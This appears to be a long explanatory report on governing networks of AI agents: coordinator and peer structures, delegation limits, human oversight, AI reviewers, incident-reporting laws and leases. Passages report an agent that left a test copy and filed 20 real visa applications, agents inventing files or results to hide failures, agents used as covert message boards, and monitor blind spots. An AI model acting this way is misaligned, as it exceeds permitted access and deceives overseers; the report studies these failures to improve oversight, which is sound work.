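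In a network of equal peers, no agent can order the others to act on its mistake, but none can settle a dispute either, so the most persuasive agent may win. Reid and colleagues cite a study of debating agents in which one persuasive adversary reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Using stronger models may not solve this. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached near-total agreement and corrected hardly any errors, while small ones stayed more independent. It suggests that larger models defer to each other more because they argue more persuasively.

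Peers also need a way to divide the work. Tomašev and colleagues propose a market in which agents bid for tasks, and an agent that fails to deliver may have to pay the extra cost of replacing it. They warn that a task could move back and forth between barely qualified agents, and suggest waiting periods and rising fees to prevent this.

In a layered network, a mistaken coordinator in the middle misleads only the agents below it. But each extra layer adds another chance to misread the original goal and leaves the people at the top knowing less about the agents at the bottom.

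### How much a coordinator's checks can help

A coordinator that reads its workers' results can catch some of their mistakes. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models this by assuming that workers err independently, that the coordinator detects a fixed share of errors, and that the job fails if even one error survives. With *n* workers that each err with probability *p*, and a coordinator that catches and repairs a share *d* of the errors, the probability of failure is

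1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *d*)]ⁿ.

Suppose fifty workers each err independently 1% of the time, and any uncaught error makes the whole job fail. Without checks, the job fails 39% of the time. If a coordinator catches three quarters of the errors, the failure rate falls to 12%.

The coordinator can make mistakes too. If it misreads the whole job 5% of the time, the failure rate rises from 12% to 16%, still much better than the 39% for workers without a coordinator. It would have to misread about 31% of jobs before the team did that badly. But this calculation treats all failures as equally bad, when a misreading by the coordinator may spoil all fifty parts of a job and a worker's error may spoil only one.

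The formula also assumes that the coordinator is equally good at catching every error, which is unlikely if it runs on the same model as its workers.

### A test of five arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, is the largest controlled comparison of these structures. Its revised version covers 260 combinations of model, task and structure. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave every structure the same tools and instructions and a comparable amount of computing.

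One arrangement was a single agent. The others were teams of up to four agents: independent agents, agents under a coordinator, peers that debated, and a mixture of coordinator and peer links. The independent agents couldn't communicate, and the program that collected their answers joined them without comparing them or taking a vote. That team had no way to catch errors, so it is a weak baseline for judging the others.

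The table shows a single agent's average success rate on five tasks, and how much higher or lower each team's rate was, as a percentage of the single agent's.

| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Coordinator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |
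| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |

Peers did better than a coordinated team on three of the five tasks. Kim and colleagues attribute the peers' advantage on the web to exploring many routes at once, and their advantage on office tasks to working in parallel and duplicating some of each other's work. The coordinated team led in financial analysis by a fairly small margin, 63.1% to 60.9%. On a sixth task, operating a computer through typed commands, it did 19% worse than a single agent.

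The mixed teams had the smallest losses of any team on Minecraft (39%) and software (2%). But by the paper's estimate, they needed about six times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well, while the coordinated teams and the peers needed just under four times as many.

Every kind of team did badly at Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. A coordinator split the work among separate agents for researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although only the crafting was necessary. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could read company filings while another read the news.

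Across all the tasks, teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If the same threshold applies to newer models, fewer tasks will benefit from a team as single agents improve. A statistical model based on such patterns picked the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in scores.

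### What "17.2 times" means

The paper's best-known result is that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, peers 7.8 times, mixed teams 5.1 times and coordinated agents 4.4 times. On the paper's averages, though, independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as a single agent. They succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 46.6% for a single agent. The 17.2 figure can't be a ratio of failure rates, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the time, and a team that failed at everything would have failed only 1.9 times as often.

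Kim and colleagues distinguish the two measures. The ratio of failure rates is about 1.1 to 1.3, while 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates of the extra computing caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in each run's records. These estimates can't be ratios of total computing, because the independent teams used only about 1.6 times as many tokens as a single agent. Their scale is therefore hard to interpret, and they are best treated as a ranking.

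Even the ranking may not matter much for whether teams succeed. When the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, error amplification had no statistically significant link with success. Checking may still help, since efficiency and errors are hard to separate, but the 17.2 figure is poor evidence that a coordinator prevents most failures.

Other papers have repeated the figures without making this distinction. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites them alongside its own theorem that a team of *n* agents without checks fails at most *n* times as often as one agent, so a team of four would fail at most four times as often.

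### Overload, delay and a missing coordinator

A coordinator can slow a network down well before it reaches its capacity. Suppose that each of fifty workers sends the coordinator one request an hour, at random times, and that the coordinator needs a minute on average to answer, with a good deal of random variation. In the standard model of a queue, the average time from request to answer is

1 ÷ (60 − 50) hours = 6 minutes.

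With 55 workers the delay is 12 minutes, and with 59 it is an hour. With 60 or more, the queue grows without limit. So a coordinator that seems to cope well with 50 workers may fail when 10 more are added.

Dividing the workers among five coordinators cuts the average wait to 1.2 minutes. If each coordinator passes a fifth of its requests to a sixth one above it, those requests take about 2.4 minutes in total. But if the lower coordinators have to refer every request upwards, the top one again receives fifty requests an hour, and the average wait rises to 7.2 minutes, which is longer than with no extra layer. An extra layer therefore saves time only if the lower coordinators can decide most requests themselves.

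Management researchers call the number of people one manager can supervise effectively the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents and to the people who oversee them. The researchers give no number, because the right span depends on how complex and critical the work is. If a person spends ten minutes on each request in the example, fifty agents need at least nine people to oversee them.

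A single coordinator is also a single point of failure. If it is unavailable 1% of the time, the network has no coordinator for about seven hours a month. A backup with the same reliability would reduce this to about four minutes if the two fail independently. Two copies of one model on the same servers may well fail together. The backup also needs a way to detect when it should take over, or the workers could receive conflicting orders from two coordinators acting at once.

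Operators can divide the four powers among agents. A coordinator can assign the work while every worker keeps the right to stop its own part and warn those who rely on it. Letting any worker halt the whole network would be riskier. If each of fifty workers raised a false alarm once every 1,000 hours, the network would stop needlessly about every 20 hours.

On this evidence, a coordinator seems most useful when it isn't close to overload and the job divides into separate parts whose results it can check. Peers do better in wide searches. A single agent is probably better than either for a sequence of closely linked steps.

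### When an agent should question an instruction

The right to refuse is of little use if agents never exercise it. Tomašev and colleagues use two ideas from research on people to explain why they might not. One is the "authority gradient", a term from aviation for a gap in rank or experience large enough to disrupt communication. Junior crew members may keep quiet about a senior pilot's mistake, and a senior pilot may leave out something a junior doesn't know. An AI agent may likewise accept a bad instruction because its training rewarded it for being agreeable and following orders.

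The "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking about them. Tomašev and colleagues argue that for current AI agents, it includes nearly everything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. Suppose a manager asks for inactive customer accounts to be deleted and defines "inactive" as unused for five years. A coordinating agent passes on the request without the definition, and a second agent takes "inactive" to mean unused for ninety days. The instruction looks harmless at every step, so a third agent deletes the accounts of thousands of current customers.

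They propose that agents should learn to recognise when an instruction is permissible but ambiguous, and then challenge it or ask a person. Doing this sparingly is difficult. If the fifty agents in the earlier example questioned 1% of their combined 600 actions an hour, and each question took someone ten minutes, answering them would be a full-time job. People who receive too many questions also start approving everything, as users of coding agents did.

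Nobody has tested this proposal as a whole. The paper's accounts of span of control and the authority gradient draw on studies of people, so it is uncertain how well they describe AI agents. In Becker and colleagues' debates, a one-sentence warning helped agents, which gives a little indirect support for teaching agents to question what they receive. But those agents were judging a text, and refusing a coordinator's order may be harder.

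### A chain of three agents

Delegation transfers authority (the right to act) and responsibility (the duty to do the task). Accountability means having to answer for the result. Tomašev and colleagues propose a scheme in which an agent that subdelegates a task stays accountable for the result and passes on only the authority that the next agent needs.

Suppose a company asks agent A to arrange its staff's travel to a conference. A hands the flights to agent B, and B hands one traveller's flight to agent C.

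| Agent | Spending limit | Permissions | May it subdelegate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | Read staff calendars; book and cancel flights and hotels | Yes |
| B | $3,000 | Book flights for five named travellers | Yes, for single flights |
| C | $800 | Book one flight for one traveller on one date | No |

Each agent can add restrictions but can't remove any. If B mistakenly gave C a limit of $5,000, C could still spend no more than $3,000, because B's own limit would still apply. An error or break-in at the end of the chain can therefore do less damage than one at the beginning. The last column also matters because an agent may be competent to book a flight but not to judge which other agents it can trust.

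Several agents can overspend together even when each has a smaller limit than the agent that delegated to them. If B has a $3,000 limit and gives five agents $800 each, they could spend $4,000 in total. To prevent this, the payment system has to deduct every purchase from a shared $3,000 balance.

The company can revoke any agent's authority. A can revoke B's and C's, and B can revoke C's. Revoking B's authority should also cancel C's, since C's came from B. Reductions should carry down in the same way, so if the company cuts A's limit to $2,000, B can no longer have a limit of $3,000.

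These changes work only if someone checks the current limit when the agent acts. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that starts negotiating with authority to spend $20,000. Its principal notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it agrees to a price above the new limit, and the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process to try to get out of the deal. Authority that expires unless someone renews it would limit how long an outdated permission could last.

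Tomašev and colleagues suggest putting such restrictions into digital tokens that each agent in the chain can narrow further. Security engineers described tokens like these in 2014, but the version for AI agents is a proposal. Existing standards cover only parts of the scheme. According to the paper, in February 2026 the Model Context Protocol had no built-in way to restrict a tool to particular operations, such as reading but not writing. AP2, a payment protocol for agents, could cap what an agent spends but couldn't check whether the agent had done the work.

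### Who answers for the result

If C books a flight on the wrong day, who is accountable depends on who runs the agents. When all three belong to the company, an employee has to answer for the mistake, because an agent can't pay damages or lose its job. Reid and colleagues recommend linking each agent to a named owner and giving it credentials that no one else uses. Otherwise the company might find out which agent made the booking but not who was in charge of that agent.

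Suppose instead that B belongs to a travel agency and C to a ticket seller. The company has no contract with the seller. Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability should follow the contracts, so that the company claims its loss from the agency and the agency claims from the seller. If the seller is bankrupt, the agency bears the loss. This gives the agency a reason to choose its subcontractors carefully and check their work.

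For longer chains, they suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Presumably the agent's owner would pay. Firebreaks would make it clearer who has to pay, but asking the principal would bring back some of the delay that delegation was supposed to avoid. They also warn against putting a person in the chain merely to take the blame, without real control over the outcome.

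### When no single organisation is in charge

The chain from the company to the ticket seller crosses two organisational boundaries, and the company loses some of its powers at each. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent. In a "federated" setting, several organisations share rules, which they may negotiate among themselves or accept from a platform such as an online marketplace. In an open environment, agents interact without any common authority. The table shows what an organisation can do in each setting.

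| Power | One organisation governs all | Several share rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an agent | Any agent | Its own, though a platform may suspend others | Its own only |
| Read the records | All of them | Its own, and any that others agree to share | Its own only |
| Set common rules | By its own decision | By agreement, or on the platform's terms | Only through voluntary standards |
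| Find out whom an agent acts for | From its own register | Through a shared identity system | Often impossible |
| Test the whole network | Alone | Only with the others | Only by simulating strangers' agents |
| Reverse a deal | Usually | With the other side's consent or through a dispute process | Possibly not at all |

The first boundary limits the company's power to act alone. If B belongs to a travel agency, the company can cancel B's permission to spend company money, but it can't shut B down or see why B chose a particular seller. A contract can restore some of these powers, for example by requiring the agency to keep records and to stop B when asked. But the company has to rely on the agency to comply, and a request to another organisation will often take longer than an order to its own staff.

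A platform can act as a central authority for organisations that don't trust one another. It can confirm who owns each agent, watch for patterns that no participant could see alone, and suspend an agent that breaks the rules. It also has the weaknesses of a single coordinator on a larger scale, because every participant depends on it to stay available and make good decisions.

In an open environment, nobody can force agents to identify themselves or shut them down across organisations. Reid and colleagues see two ways for a company to operate there. It can give its agent a narrow job and few tools, so that even a hostile stranger can't make it do much harm, or it can join others in adopting voluntary standards and avoid agents that don't follow them. Some infrastructure for this exists, such as Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets a shop and the banks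 involved recognise that an AI agent is buying something on a cardholder's behalf. But general systems for checking agents' identities and reputations are still immature, and the agents being checked could manipulate them.

A company can also leave the simplest setting without noticing. If it builds a customer-service agent for people and a customer sends an AI agent instead, the network includes an agent that the company doesn't govern. Reid and colleagues use the three settings to sort risks, and don't measure how well the controls in each one work. Still, an operator can use the settings to check an emergency plan. A plan that depends on stopping every agent will fail if some belong to someone else, and the operator may then have to cut off those agents' access to its money, data and systems.

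## What should agents report, and who can act on it in time?

The power to stop an agent is of little use to someone who doesn't know anything is wrong. An operator can find out in five main ways, which differ in what they catch, how long they take and how much work they create.

| Arrangement | What it catches best | Delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Single dangerous actions, including irreversible ones | None, but the agent has to wait | Frequent interruptions and tired reviewers |
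| Live monitoring | Agents that are stuck or have misunderstood the task | Seconds to minutes | Constant attention |
| Reports by exception | Problems that the agent or its software can recognise | Minutes, if someone is free to respond | Little work, but no warning of other problems |
| Sampled audits | Faults that keep recurring | Minutes to days, depending on how common the fault is | Grows with the size of the sample |
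| Review afterwards | Bad methods behind plausible results | Hours to weeks | Long records to read |

An operator can combine these and save the most careful checks for the actions that need them. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of nearly a million actions by agents that use its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the fifty agents in the earlier example, which together take 600 actions an hour, would take about five irreversible actions an hour, few enough for a person to consider each one carefully. This figure is a rough guide, because Claude judged which actions were irreversible and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. The operator's software would also have to recognise an irreversible action before it happened.

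### How reviewers become overloaded

Suppose a reviewer takes a minute on average to handle an alert, and so can handle 60 an hour, and alerts arrive at random times. The formula used for an overloaded coordinator shows that an alert spends an average of 10 minutes waiting and in review when 54 arrive an hour, and an hour when 59 do. At 60 or above, the backlog grows without limit. A manager could easily miss the danger, because a reviewer who gets 54 alerts an hour is still idle 10% of the time.

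At 59 alerts an hour, a second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the average time to handle an alert, including the wait, from an hour to about 80 seconds. Dealing with urgent alerts first also helps. If six of 54 alerts an hour are urgent and a single reviewer drops everything else for them, the urgent ones take just over a minute each on average, while the others take about 11 minutes. But the reviewer must be able to tell which alerts are urgent before reading them in full.

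### What a random check finds

An auditor who checks a random 2% of actions has much less to read. If an agent keeps making the same mistake and the auditor always recognises it, the average number of faulty actions up to the one that the auditor catches is

1 ÷ 0.02 = 50.

How long the fault goes undetected depends a good deal on chance. It has a 36% chance of going undetected through its first 50 actions and a 5% chance through 150. If the auditor recognises only half of the faulty actions it checks, the average number of actions until detection doubles to 100.

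How long sampling takes to catch a fault depends on how many agents share it. An agent that gets all of its 12 actions an hour wrong would continue for just over four hours on average before one was sampled. If all fifty agents made the same mistake, the average would be five minutes, in which time they would take 50 faulty actions. Sampling is therefore good at catching correlated errors, provided that the auditor checks the sample promptly, but a single disastrous action has a 98% chance of escaping. Auditing would also be a full-time job, because the fifty agents would produce 12 actions to audit every hour and each takes five minutes.

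### What overseers need

Passi and Singh studied oversight in the computational biology laboratory where an agent used one fly to represent a whole group. Biologists and computer scientists there test whether coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept. The team sets a task, runs the agents under fixed conditions, and then studies the results and logs, rather than watching the agents continuously.

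Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four components: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Overseers need to know what an agent can do and how it tends to fail, observe its steps and assumptions as well as its final answer, and control its tools, data and permissions. Without all three, they can't intervene before a small error grows. A pause button, for example, doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Developers tend to provide one anyway, because it is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

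An auditor has to trace an agent's steps rather than rely on the agent's explanation, because a language model's account of its own reasoning can be incomplete or wrong.

Monitoring works better when overseers know what to look for. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as planted or swinging. The lead researcher checked the labels with a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so if the two lines don't alternate, there is an error earlier in the analysis. This check takes seconds, but it can miss subtler errors. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can wrongly shift every label by one video frame, while the code still runs and the plot still looks plausible.

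Overseers can also steer an agent before it starts, by limiting what it may do or telling it how to proceed. The laboratory's team disagreed about how much to tell the agent. With a short prompt, it might choose a bad method, but a long prompt could supply so much of the method that the agent's success would prove little. For an ordinary user, writing out every detail would also defeat the purpose of delegating. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt but used fewer tokens.

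These cases show how oversight can fail, but not how often it does. Interviews suggest that even experienced users take shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers put effort into oversight before the agent started, by configuring it and planning with it. But they found the agent's code hard to review afterwards, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

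### How oversight can erode skill

People who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice doing it themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseers can lose the skills they need to catch mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may lose the instinct for spotting a strategic omission.

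Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of their work. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may lead agents to write more of these summaries, which makes careful review even harder.

The paper argues from other people's studies, and its evidence is uneven. Some comes from users' own accounts, and some from studies of other activities, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. The paper doesn't show the feedback loop operating in any deployed agent. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while the work continues.

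Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations combine several remedies. Reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, take breaks, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the work without AI. An organisation could also plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether reviewers catch them. This would directly measure how well review works, but it would add to the queue. In the earlier example, adding two planted alerts an hour to the existing 54 would raise the average delay from 10 minutes to 15. They acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse.

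Asking people about fewer, larger decisions may also help. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans probably contain more to disagree with, so closer attention is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### When agents ask and when people interrupt

Reporting by exception works only if the agent or its software recognises a problem. Anthropic found some evidence that agents can do this. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software company Cosmic, Anthropic found that Claude asked a question in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and a person interrupted it in 7.1%.

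Claude most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval for an action (11%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and less often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An agent may not know that it lacks context, so its questions can't fully replace a person's interruptions.

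Anthropic doesn't know whether Claude stopped at the right moments, and Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping. An agent that asks about unclear requests may not report its own misconduct. In the attack on Hugging Face, hardly any agents considered telling a person.

People may be less involved where the work is harder. Among agents Anthropic's customers had built, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic therefore advises against rules that require a person to approve every action, and suggests asking whether people can notice problems and step in. Such rules would also make Anthropic's products less convenient, but these figures support its point.

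### What a report should contain

In a network, actions that are harmless individually can together cause harm. Suppose a marketing agent makes a shared folder readable by anyone with the link, so a printing firm can download a brochure. A sales agent saves a customer list in the same folder. A support agent then emails the link to someone who asked for the brochure. A reviewer might reasonably approve each action alone, but together the actions have leaked the customer list.

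Reporting thresholds can create the same problem. If agents have to report only refunds above $100, fifty agents could each refund $90 to the same customer. The company would lose $4,500 without receiving a report.

A useful report therefore needs enough information to connect it with others. For the customer list, it might contain the following.

| Part of the report | Example | What it helps a reviewer do |
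|---|---|---|
| Identity | Sales agent 14, started by coordinator 2 for the head of sales | Find out who can stop the agent |
| Sources | Coordinator 2 supplied the location of the folder | Trace a false claim to its origin |
| Uncertainty | Did not check who can open the folder | Decide what to check first |
| Links to other actions | Marketing agent 3 changed the folder's settings 20 minutes earlier | See the combined effect |

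Sources also show how much independent evidence there is. If three agents report that a supplier has passed its safety checks, but all three relied on the same email, their reports count as only one confirmation. The defence in *From Spark to Fire* recorded the origin of claims partly for this reason.

The software around an agent should record identities and links, because the agent's account may be false. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by inventing files or results, and suggest comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs. Uncertainty is harder to record automatically, because often only the agent can report it. A specific statement such as "did not check who can open the folder" is probably more useful than a confidence of 80%, because a reviewer can act on the statement and later check whether it was true.

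Even the company that supplies the model can have difficulty linking an agent's actions. Anthropic, for example, cannot reliably tell which separate requests from its customers belong to the same agent's session. The customer can solve this by giving every task a reference number that each agent passes on when it delegates. When a task passes between organisations, the number works only if both agree to keep it.

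A report also has to reach someone who can stop the agents it names, or find the person who can.

### AI that reviews AI

An AI reviewer can check every action before it happens, and it doesn't get tired. Anthropic's classifier, unlike the paid testers, blocked about the same share of dangerous commands however long a session lasted. AI review also saves time. Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

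How often the classifier is wrong depends heavily on the test.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Artificial attacks that Apollo Research inserted into coding sessions | 7%, after improvements | Not reported |
| Anthropic's figures for real use | 17% | 0.4% |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% | 19.8% |

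The last two rows come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* and from a summary of its results in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The first quotes Anthropic's figures and describes an independent test. The test used requests that had a clear purpose but left the exact target or risk unclear, such as an instruction to clean up old files. Of the 253 actions that followed, only 160 reached the classifier, largely because it didn't monitor file edits. The classifier missed 70% of the dangerous actions it examined.

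The 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary work. The researchers chose difficult cases, tested the classifier with an older model (Claude Sonnet 4.6), and used another Claude model for much of the grading. But ambiguous requests are also where an operator most needs a reviewer, as in the earlier example of the inactive customer accounts.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those with automatic review. These sessions are closer to normal use, but a model graded the harm, and people who chose automatic review may have been doing different work.

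The false-alarm rate determines how much work is left for people. If the fifty agents take 600 actions an hour in total and nearly all are harmless, a rate of 0.4% would produce two or three false alarms an hour. A rate of 19.8% would produce about 119, almost twice as many as the reviewer in the queueing example could handle.

An AI reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots, especially if both run on the same model. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its actions and the reviewer misses 10% of those mistakes, about 0.1% of actions will be uncaught mistakes. But if half of the agent's mistakes come from a misreading that the reviewer shares and so never catches, and the reviewer still misses 10% of the rest, the rate rises to 0.55%, more than five times as high.

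The tests in the table don't show how many of the classifier's misses were of this kind. Indirect evidence gives reason for caution. Language models often choose the same wrong answer, and the agents that helped METR study the Hugging Face attack sometimes adopted the attackers' viewpoint. Using a different model as the reviewer, or one that can look up information the agent didn't have, should reduce the risk. An operator can estimate the remaining risk by having people audit a random sample of the actions the AI reviewer allowed.

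The reviewer also needs a way to refer decisions to a person. If Anthropic's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This involves the user after repeated blocks, but not when the classifier wrongly lets everything through.

### Duties to report incidents

Regulators and other companies may also need to know about an incident. Three American states have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents.

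| State | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|
| California | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

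The details come from National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) and National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The California and New York laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A business that only uses agents generally has no duty under these laws, though other laws, such as those on data breaches, may apply.

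These deadlines are too long to help anyone stop a fast-moving incident. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, and OpenAI discovered its part in the attack on Hugging Face a week after the attack ended. The reports can still help prevent the next incident if the right people see them. New York exempts them from its public records law, so other companies may learn little from them unless officials pass on the lessons.

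The definitions also exclude many incidents that would be useful warnings. For example, California's definition covers loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. State officials said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that a reporting threshold based on injury would have missed. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and Anthropic disclosed this in October. Anthropic told the government about the incident even though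 the department had processed none of the applications and nobody was hurt.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but its statement is not a statute. Hoefer reports that the task force then put a defence official in charge of designing a reporting process, while three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. A bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require reports within seven days of discovery, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The bill would cover models that try to evade human oversight, apparently even if nobody is hurt.

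In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in employment and education, to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this as an early warning system that would help authorities identify harmful patterns. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

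The AI Act has separate reporting duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation after such a report. The authorities may therefore have to rely largely on the developer's account of what its agents did.

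## How can a network stop an error, contain it and undo the damage?

Incident reports usually come too late to limit the current damage, so an operator also needs measures that work while people are still investigating. These measures limit how far an error spreads, stop agents from acting on it, or repair what agents have already done. All of them have drawbacks, and several can cause new failures.

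### Keeping agents apart

Besides narrowing each agent's permissions, an operator can divide a risky job so that no single agent can complete it. For example, an agent that adds suppliers to a company's records shouldn't also be able to pay them. The company then loses no money to an invented supplier unless a second agent accepts it too. An operator can also limit how far an error spreads by having fewer agents share each folder. If fifty agents read one folder, a false file in it can mislead 49 others, but if each group of ten has its own folder, the file can directly mislead only nine. But useful information also stays within its group, and someone may have to correct the same error in five places.

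Agents that seem separate can still be connected. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined 14 public set-ups for running agents. One kept agents in separate containers (self-contained software environments), but its default settings connected the containers to a common network, which let information pass between them. Switching off the network blocked the transfer without stopping programs inside the container. In another set-up, separate attempts at a task saved their results in one workspace, where one attempt could overwrite another's files. The tests used no AI models, so they don't show that agents would have found these connections. But OpenAI's agents used a shared software store as a message board, so operators have good reason to test whether their agents are separated.

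Using different models is a weaker form of separation. The AI Village agents that searched for an imaginary contact list came from several companies, and Reid and colleagues conclude that such variety can slow the spread of a false belief without preventing it. They suggest labelling every shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it. An ordinary program that counted the contacts in the file might have worked better than another language model, because it would have found none.

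### Authority that expires

A lease is authority that ends after a set time unless someone renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed this for computers that keep copies of files from a central server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, it can use its copy without checking whether the file has changed. Before the server changes the file, it must get the holder's approval or, if it can't reach the holder, wait for the lease to expire.

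In Gray and Cheriton's measurements, keeping copies up to date with a ten-second lease took about 90% fewer messages than checking before every use. A lease that never expired would have cut the server's total traffic by only about another 4%.

For an AI agent, a lease could cover the right to make payments or change records. If the fifty agents in the earlier example have 10-minute leases and lose contact with the system that renews them, they can take at most

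50 × 12 × (10 ÷ 60) = 100

further actions, compared with 950 under the slower process. If the agents act once every 45 seconds instead, the lease has to be 90 seconds long to keep the same limit. The software that carries out the actions should enforce the lease, because a faulty agent might ignore it.

A lease limits the damage only if the renewals stop. If a program renews every lease as long as the connection works, a mistaken agent can continue for the full 95 minutes. The program could instead refuse renewals as soon as there is an unresolved alert. In the earlier example, the operator notices the error after 10 minutes, so the last lease would expire within 20 minutes and the agents would take at most 200 actions. This limit would hold even if nobody had yet decided what to do.

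Leases interrupt sound work when a healthy network loses contact. If agents renew their leases only at expiry, each lease has an average of five minutes left when contact is lost. During a 30-minute outage, the network therefore loses about 250 of the 300 sound actions it would have taken. One-hour leases would reduce the average loss to 75 actions, but a network acting on an error could then take up to 600 actions after losing contact. Operators can ease this trade-off by letting agents with expired leases continue to read files and prepare drafts.

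Leases also help a coordinator reassign a job after losing contact with a worker. The first worker may still be doing the job, so two agents might pay the same bill. The coordinator can avoid this by waiting until the first worker's lease has expired. Gray and Cheriton shorten the holder's lease to allow for slow messages and clocks that disagree. If message delays and clock differences could each account for a minute, a worker with a 10-minute lease should stop after eight.

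### When the connection breaks

Stopping is one response to a broken connection. The other is to continue with information that may be out of date. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, prove that no system can avoid this choice. Their result is known as the CAP theorem, after three properties:

- Consistency means that the system behaves as if there were only one copy of the data, so anyone who reads it gets the latest completed change.
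- Availability means that every working computer eventually answers every request it receives.
- Partition tolerance means that the system keeps its other guarantees even if the network loses any number of messages.

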